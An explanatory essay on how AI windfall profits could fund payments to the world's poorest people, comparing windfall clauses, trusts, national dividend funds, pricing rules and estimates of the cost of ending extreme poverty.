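*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* estimates how productive AI would have to be to pay for a large public program. Its benchmark is a transfer worth 11 percent of US output, or more than $3 trillion a year. Under the illustrative clause, a company with profits of 2 percent of world output would owe $245 billion, less than a tenth of that amount.

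The model assumes that AI raises productivity only on tasks that machines can already do, and that the government receives a share of the resulting income through taxes or ownership. If that share is about 15 percent, machines must become about 5.6 times as productive on those tasks as they were before AI. If it is a third, they must become only 3.2 times as productive. Under the model's formula, taking all of the income would lower the requirement to roughly 1.5 times, so each percentage point added between 15 percent and a third lowers it much more than each point added after that. For a transfer of 5 percent of output, the requirement falls to about 3.3 times with a 15 percent share and 1.9 times with a one-third share.

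These figures can be misleading because they count only what a government can collect. In the model, a monopoly makes the transfer easier to fund because it has larger profits to tax. But it also charges higher prices, including to poor people abroad.

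## How could the gains be shared so that the poorest are reached first?

Under the illustrative windfall clause, a company with profits equal to 2 percent of world output would owe $245 billion a year. Shared equally among everyone on Earth, that would be about $30 each. If it went only to the 811 million people living on less than $3 a day, each would receive about $300, ten times as much. An extra $300 would raise the income of someone on $2 a day by about 40 percent.

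### Who would get the money?

O'Keefe and colleagues left open whether poorer countries should get more money or get it sooner, but they sketched three organizations that could distribute a windfall.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to find the projects that do the most good per dollar. Many of these would be in the poorest countries, where a dollar buys more. People elsewhere might object to getting nothing, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that each country could receive a set amount, perhaps in proportion to its population. They also suggest capping what any one country can receive, to limit how much a government could gain by bribing a manager. Such a cap could hurt the poorest, because about half of them live in just eight countries.

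The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. A subsistence farmer would get the same $30 as a billionaire, although the money would help the farmer much more. The trust might also offer to buy the company, which would send some of the money back to the company's investors.

The AI for Good Fund would pay teams of specialists to use AI to advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty. Because each team would have to use AI or deal with its effects, a health team might have to rule out mosquito nets, even if nets would save more lives than any software the team could build.

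The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the original plan, which would pay the most economically vulnerable people first and build toward an income floor for everyone. The institute began spinning the plan off as a separate organization in late 2024. A nonprofit has since taken the Windfall Trust's name but would pay people in a different order. Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the new trust, suggests in *The Missing Institution* that payments begin with the poorest communities and that the floor rise as more money arrives.

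Suppose four people live on $1, $2, $3 and $4 a day. A fund's first dollar a day raises the poorest person to $2. Two more dollars raise the two poorest people to $3, and another three dollars raise three people to $4. A fund that pays in this order follows leximin at every step. Each $1 increase in the lowest income costs more than the last, because more people need the payment.

Starting with the poorest communities is easier than starting with the poorest individuals, but a landowner in a poor village could then get money before a homeless person in a richer city.

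Yelizarova also wants people to have a lasting legal claim to a share of AI's wealth, and Russia's experience in the 1990s shows how that can go wrong. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but many people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold them cheaply to brokers. People in extreme poverty would be under even more pressure to sell. A regular payment that they can't sell in advance would protect them better than a tradable share.

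### Funds that stop at the border

Existing public dividend funds serve limited groups. Alaska pays each resident roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a year from its oil fund, and the state can cut the payment when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays each member $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments and keeps children's shares in trust until they grow up. In 2021, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a fund that would hold shares in large companies and pay all US citizens.

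National funds can work very well for the people they cover, but very few of those people are among the world's poorest. If the fund in Senator Sanders's bill met his expectations, it would pay out $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American. The best current estimate is that reducing extreme poverty to 1 percent of the world's population would cost a similar amount, $304 billion a year.

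If a government sent a tenth of the $350 billion abroad, each American would still get about $900, and 811 million people would get an average of $43 each. Voters would have to agree to this every time the budget was tight, and the recipients abroad couldn't vote.

### Sharing before there are profits

A windfall clause pays nothing until a company has become extraordinarily rich. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, by Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, argues for spreading ownership and opportunity earlier, so that wealth never becomes so concentrated. Huang and Manning doubt that anyone could hold such a powerful company to its promise, or that governments would let one grow so large. The US government broke up the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, even though its revenue at its peak was less than 2 percent of US output.

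Their case against the clause is weaker than they suggest because they understate how much it would collect. They write that a company with profits equal to 10 percent of world output would give away less than 2 percent of its profits, but under the illustrative brackets it would give away about 18 percent. Their objection about power doesn't depend on this figure.

Predistribution doesn't automatically favor the poorest either. Huang and Manning suggest encouraging AI companies to sell shares to the public, but people on $2 a day have no savings to invest. They also suggest sharing computing power between countries, which would first help engineers and their employers. Their other ideas are more promising for poor people, such as paying for AI tools in health care and farming, supporting more languages before releasing a model, and extending internet access. Even these might help less than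 expected, since many Kenyan households gained little from an electricity connection when they couldn't afford appliances.

GovAI distinguishes three ways of sharing AI's benefits internationally. A country or company can share the resources needed to build AI, such as chips, data and expertise. It can share access to finished systems, for example through cheap apps or models that anyone can download. Or it can share the money from AI, through cash payments, company shares or a development fund. Only money can directly help a person who has no phone or electricity. But sharing access can begin before there is a windfall, and GovAI recommends starting now with low-risk projects such as basic digital infrastructure.

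Governments' motives for sharing AI also affect who benefits. GovAI notes that some may want to help poor countries grow or develop their own technology, while others may want allies, customers or support for their preferred rules. A government looking for allies will favor countries useful to it, which may not be the poorest ones. It could also threaten to withdraw access to control what a poorer country does. GovAI adds that sharing might be unnecessary if markets spread AI quickly anyway, and that it could make dangerous systems more widely available.

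*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training, and measures to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what countries need in place before they are ready to take part. These conditions make sense for powerful AI models, but the poorest countries would probably take longest to meet them. Giving cash to a farming family doesn't spread dangerous capabilities, so there is no safety reason to make the family wait until its government is ready for advanced AI.

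### Should a company simply charge less?

An AI company could also share its gains by lowering its prices. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out what a company with market power should charge if it cares about society as well as profit. Their rule is

(P − MC) / P = M / ε

P is the price, and MC is the marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit). ε (epsilon) measures how strongly customers respond to price, and M represents the company's motives. A company that cares only about profit has an M of 1. One that wants as many people as possible to use AI, so long as each use is worth its cost, has an M of 0 and charges the marginal cost. Concern for workers whom AI might replace raises M, especially if they are poor.

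Suppose a service costs $10 to supply and ε is 3, the value Lehr and Restrepo use for the long run. A company that cares only about profit charges $15. Leaving aside concern for workers, a company willing to give up a dollar of profit to create two dollars of value for society has an M of 0.5 and charges $12. The lower price nearly doubles sales and reduces profit by about 22 percent.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 American occupations, supposing in each case that AI could do the work at half the cost. They conclude that a socially minded company should charge close to cost except in the very short run, when higher prices would give workers time to find other jobs. A company that cares about profit, welfare and stable jobs would at first charge 33 percent above cost for AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15 percent above cost for AI that replaces highly paid ones. In the long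 run it would charge 20 percent above cost for both.

Even a company that cared about inequality ten times as much as the US tax system implies would raise its markup over cost by only about one percentage point on AI that replaces low-paid workers. One reason is that low-paid workers often live in households that aren't poor. American cashiers, for example, live on average in households near the middle of the income distribution. Another is that many of the poorest households earn nothing from work, so they have no wages to lose to AI. But the same company would halve its markup on AI that replaces the highest-paid workers, because cheaper AI would benefit everyone else at the expense of people who are mostly well off.

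These results cover only the United States, and Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, which such advice would affect. The results also provide little evidence about people who can't buy AI at any realistic price. A price drop from $15 to $12 doesn't help a family without electricity, and it leaves less profit to share under a windfall clause. A company that wanted to help both groups could charge the full price in rich countries and close to cost in poor ones.

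Lehr and Restrepo argue against taxing AI to protect workers, because a monopoly already charges too much and a tax would raise prices further. That objection applies to taxes on the use of AI, but not to a windfall clause, which takes a share of profits and so doesn't change the company's most profitable price.

### What would a global floor cost?

If a fund knew exactly how much everyone consumed, it could give each poor person the amount they lacked and give nothing to anyone else. This would cost about 0.08 percent of world output. But surveys of living standards typically cover between one person in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and people would have reason to understate their consumption if payments depended on it.

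Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, estimate the cost without assuming that knowledge. They use surveys from 34 countries with 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people, whom they define by the World Bank's older line of $2.15 a day. Their method works as follows:

1. A detailed survey records what a sample of households consume, along with traits that officials can check, such as family size, housing materials, appliances and location.
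2. An algorithm learns how consumption varies among households with the same traits. It estimates the whole range, because two families with identical houses may live very differently.
3. The algorithm sets a payment for each combination of traits, so that the total shortfall below the poverty line is as small as the budget allows.
4. Officials record the traits of every household in the country and pay the amounts the algorithm has set.

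For example, suppose four people in thatched houses live on $0.80, $1.20, $1.60 and $2.00 a day, and four in metal-roofed houses live on $1.50, $2.50, $3.50 and $4.50. Officials can see only the roofs. Everyone in the thatched houses is poor, but only one in four people in the metal-roofed houses is, so the first payments go to the thatched houses. Once each person there gets $0.95, only one in four is still poor, and people in the metal-roofed houses have an equal claim to the next dollar.

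Raising all eight people to the poverty line takes $1.35 for each person in a thatched house and $0.65 for each of the others, or $8 a day in total. Their combined shortfall is $3.65, so more than half of the money exceeds what they need to reach the line. Giving all eight people $2.15 each would cost $17.20 a day.

Sahoo and colleagues prove that minimizing the shortfall in this way also minimizes the highest poverty rate in any group of households with the same traits, which makes it a kind of maximin for groups. They test the payments on households that the algorithm hasn't seen but whose true consumption they know from the surveys. The table gives the yearly cost of reducing extreme poverty to 1 percent in each of the 34 countries. Some of the figures are calculated from the percentages they report.

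| Payment rule | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Exact payments, with perfect knowledge of consumption | $52 billion |
| Payments that vary with household traits | $211 billion |
| One payment size per country, for selected households | $293 billion |
| Payments that vary only with region and urban or rural location | $306 billion |
| The same payment to everyone in a country | $370 billion |
| $2.15 a day to everyone | $1.1 trillion |

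Paying according to household traits costs $4 for every $1 reduction in the shortfall, but only 19 percent as much as giving everyone $2.15 a day. The advantage is smallest in the poorest countries, where there are few better-off people to leave out. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, 84 percent of people in the survey were extremely poor.

Sahoo and colleagues extend the results to other countries and estimate that reducing extreme poverty to 1 percent of the world's population would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28 percent of world output. In the 23 countries covered by their 2025 version, the cost was 5.5 times the reduction in the shortfall. In that version, they estimated the global cost at roughly 0.3 percent of world output, or $318 billion according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The two estimates are reassuringly close, although they come from the same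 team and similar methods.

The choice of moral standard makes little difference here. Sahoo and colleagues also designed payments to raise the average logarithm of consumption, the measure a prioritarian with a γ of 1 would use if consumption measured well-being. Payments designed to reduce the shortfall did only 1 percent worse by that standard. They also reduced the number of poor people slightly more cheaply than payments designed for that purpose, because finding people just below the poverty line requires more detailed predictions.

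The choice of poverty line affects the cost more. The World Bank's current line of $3 a day raises the cost in the 34 countries by 64 percent, to $347 billion.

Someone who judges by the worst-off should also worry about the last 1 percent, about 80 million people, who could include some of the very poorest, such as a destitute widow in a house that looks comfortable. Reaching all of them would require paying almost everyone. Surveys also tend to miss refugees and displaced people. Sahoo and colleagues calculate that giving all of them $2.15 a day would raise the total cost only from 0.28 to 0.32 percent of world output.

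### Could a windfall clause pay for it?

Under the illustrative brackets, one company would have to earn about 2.36 percent of world output to owe 0.28 percent of it. In today's economy, that means a yearly profit of about $2.8 trillion, or 17 times what Alphabet earned in 2025. All the money owed would have to go to the poorest, leaving nothing for laid-off workers elsewhere. If using the $3 line also raised the global cost by 64 percent, the company would have to earn about 3.25 percent of world output.

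If ten companies shared the same profits equally, the clause would collect almost none of the money for the poor. Each company would earn about 0.236 percent of world output, which is too little to reach the 20 percent bracket, so it would owe only 1 percent of its profits above the 0.1 percent threshold. Together the ten would owe about 0.014 percent of world output, or $16 billion, which is a twentieth of the cost.

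A competitive AI industry would probably be better for customers, so it would be perverse if help for the poorest depended on a monopoly. Companies could avoid this by applying the brackets to their combined profits or by promising a flat share. About 12 percent of profits would cover the whole cost, however many companies earned them.

The four technology companies that have passed the lowest threshold would currently owe about $890 million in total, which would cover about one day of the $304 billion needed each year. Even if the clause someday paid for a whole year, the poor would need the money again the next year, when profits might be lower. A fund could save part of a windfall and spend only the returns, but at a 4 percent return it would need about $7.6 trillion to pay that much each year.

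### What happens when poor people get cash?

The best evidence on large payments comes from rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Egger and colleagues (2022), cited by Sahoo and colleagues, estimate that the local economy grew by about $2.50 for every dollar the charity gave. Recipients spent much of the money at nearby businesses, so households that received nothing gained too. Prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average. Paul Niehaus, who worked on both the Kenyan study and the cost estimates, co-founded GiveDirectly, but the random choice of villages makes the result hard to dismiss.

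Sahoo and colleagues cite two research reviews which found that cash payments tend to increase how much people work and earn, though many people worry that recipients will stop working. Someone with nothing to invest can use a payment to buy a sewing machine or cover the bus fare to a job.

The Kenyan results also show a conflict between helping the poorest and getting the most out of each dollar. Haushofer and colleagues (2025) found that the same payments raised income and consumption somewhat more in households that would otherwise have been less poor. Someone who judges by total gains might pay those households first, but a family that has to spend the money on food needs it more, even if it has less left to invest.

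Extending payments from some villages to a whole country would require money from abroad in most of the 34 countries. Across the 34, reducing extreme poverty to 1 percent would cost an average of 16 percent of national output. Few of their governments could raise that much alone, and foreign aid averages only 7 percent. Someone would also have to exchange the foreign money for local currency.

Such large inflows could raise the currency's value. Each foreign dollar would then buy less local money, and farmers who export coffee would earn less for it. One study that Sahoo and colleagues cite found that an exchange worth 1 percent of national output moves a currency by about 1.5 percent. At that rate, an exchange worth 16 percent would move it by about a quarter, but nobody has tested the estimate on that scale. Another study found much larger effects. The rise would be smaller if recipients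 spent some of the money on imported goods. A fund could start with small payments and see their effects before expanding.

Finding recipients and delivering payments costs much less than the payments themselves. Registering a household for a national program usually costs $1 to $3, and payment companies often charge 1 to 3 percent of what they send. In Togo, collecting household information would cost $16 million more than relying on satellite images, but would save $272 million by directing payments better. The information has to be kept current because families often move in and out of poverty from year to year.

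Paying people is harder in countries that are at war or lack working identity and payment systems. Sahoo and colleagues left out Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan because they couldn't find reliable exchange rates. A fund that began where payments were easiest would probably reach such countries last, although many of the worst-off live there.

Corruption is a risk in both the fund and the villages. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring several managers to approve each grant and barring managers from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country. An outside organization could also have a contractual right to sue managers who misuse the money. In a village, an official might demand a bribe to record a metal roof as thatch. Paying everyone in a poor district the same amount would remove that opportunity, but paying by location alone costs 45 percent more. Whether the extra cost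 is worthwhile depends on how much money officials would otherwise steal.

### What do people want from a global fund?

In 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reported a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. When asked which regions a fund should serve first, 64 percent chose the poorest, even if AI hadn't caused their poverty. If money was short, 55 percent would give more to fewer people in real need instead of spreading it thinly. Sixty-five percent would start where need was greatest, even if that made distribution slower.

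Respondents' answers about cash seem to conflict. When asked what they would want for their own community if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent chose free public services and only 10 percent chose cash. When asked how a global fund should deliver its help, 67 percent wanted it to send cash directly to people, and only 9 percent wanted government grants or better public services.

The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. This fits other answers, in which about 56 percent distrusted their government and 49 percent named corruption as a concern about a global fund. But people may also think a distant fund is better at sending money than at running a hospital, even where the government is honest.

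The choice between cash and services matters to the poorest because cash can't buy a service that doesn't exist. A mother with an extra $300 can pay a clinic's fees only if there is a clinic within reach. A fund might therefore do best to pay cash where people can buy what they need, and build clinics or schools where they can't.

Respondents also wanted control of the fund to change as it grew. For a new fund, 52 percent preferred a small team of experts, but 69 percent wanted a large representative council once the fund reached global scale. More respondents wanted council members chosen for their expertise than elected, and only 11 percent wanted governments to appoint them.

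The survey is weak evidence about what the world's poor want. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online research platform, and respondents needed reliable internet access. Most people in low-income countries are offline, so few of the people a global fund would pay first could have taken part. Two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and most lived in cities. The Windfall Trust, which helped run the survey, favors such a fund.
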